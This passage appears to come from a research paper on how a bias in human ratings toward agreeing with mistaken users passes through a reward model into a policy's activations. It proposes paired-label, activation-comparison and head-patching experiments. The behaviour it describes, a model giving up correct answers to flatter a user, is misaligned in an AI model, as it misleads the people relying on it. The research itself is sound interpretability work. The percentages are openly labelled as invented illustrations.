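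For ordinary ratings, researchers have studied different parts of the chain from ratings to activations in different systems. Sharma and colleagues analyzed human choices, reward models and policies at Anthropic, but not the policies' activations. Papadatos and Freedman examined the activations of a reward model, but not those of a policy trained on it. Yang and colleagues linked preference data to directions in tuned models, but preference training for those models used no separate reward model. Sun and colleagues compared base and tuned activations without measuring the ratings or rewards in between.

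None of these studies follows a single bias in human ratings through a reward model and into a policy's activations. Combining their results would not do this either, because a bias in one company's ratings may not be the one that affected another company's model.

The first missing measurement requires two sets of labels for the same response pairs, differing only in how often raters favored agreement with a mistaken user. Researchers would then fit a reward model to each set and measure how strongly its scores favor such agreement on prompts that no rater saw. Without this measurement, they could not tell whether a reward model had failed to learn the bias or a policy had failed to respond to it.

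They would also need to measure the internal features of the starting policy and the two policies trained from it in the same way. If a sycophancy direction were equally strong in all three, the ratings would not have created it. But the ratings might still have changed which prompts activate it or how much it affects the answer, as the addressivity experiments suggest, so measuring the direction's strength alone would not be enough.

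Finally, researchers would have to intervene on the model to connect the internal change to the change in behavior. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the policy trained on biased ratings abandons 40% of its correct answers and the other policy abandons 25%. Researchers could copy the outputs of the opinion heads from the second policy into the first while both process the same conversation. If the first policy's rate fell from 40% to 28%, those heads would account for about 12 of the 15 percentage points that the biased ratings had added. As a control, researchers could copy the outputs of randomly chosen heads to estimate how much of the fall came from mixing two networks.

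Part of this is possible with existing models. Comparing the attention heads and directions in Blank and colleagues' two versions of OLMo 3 would show what a reversed preference changes inside a model. But a rule about model size determined the preference labels, and DPO used them without a separate reward model, so the comparison could not trace those changes back to human ratings or a reward model.
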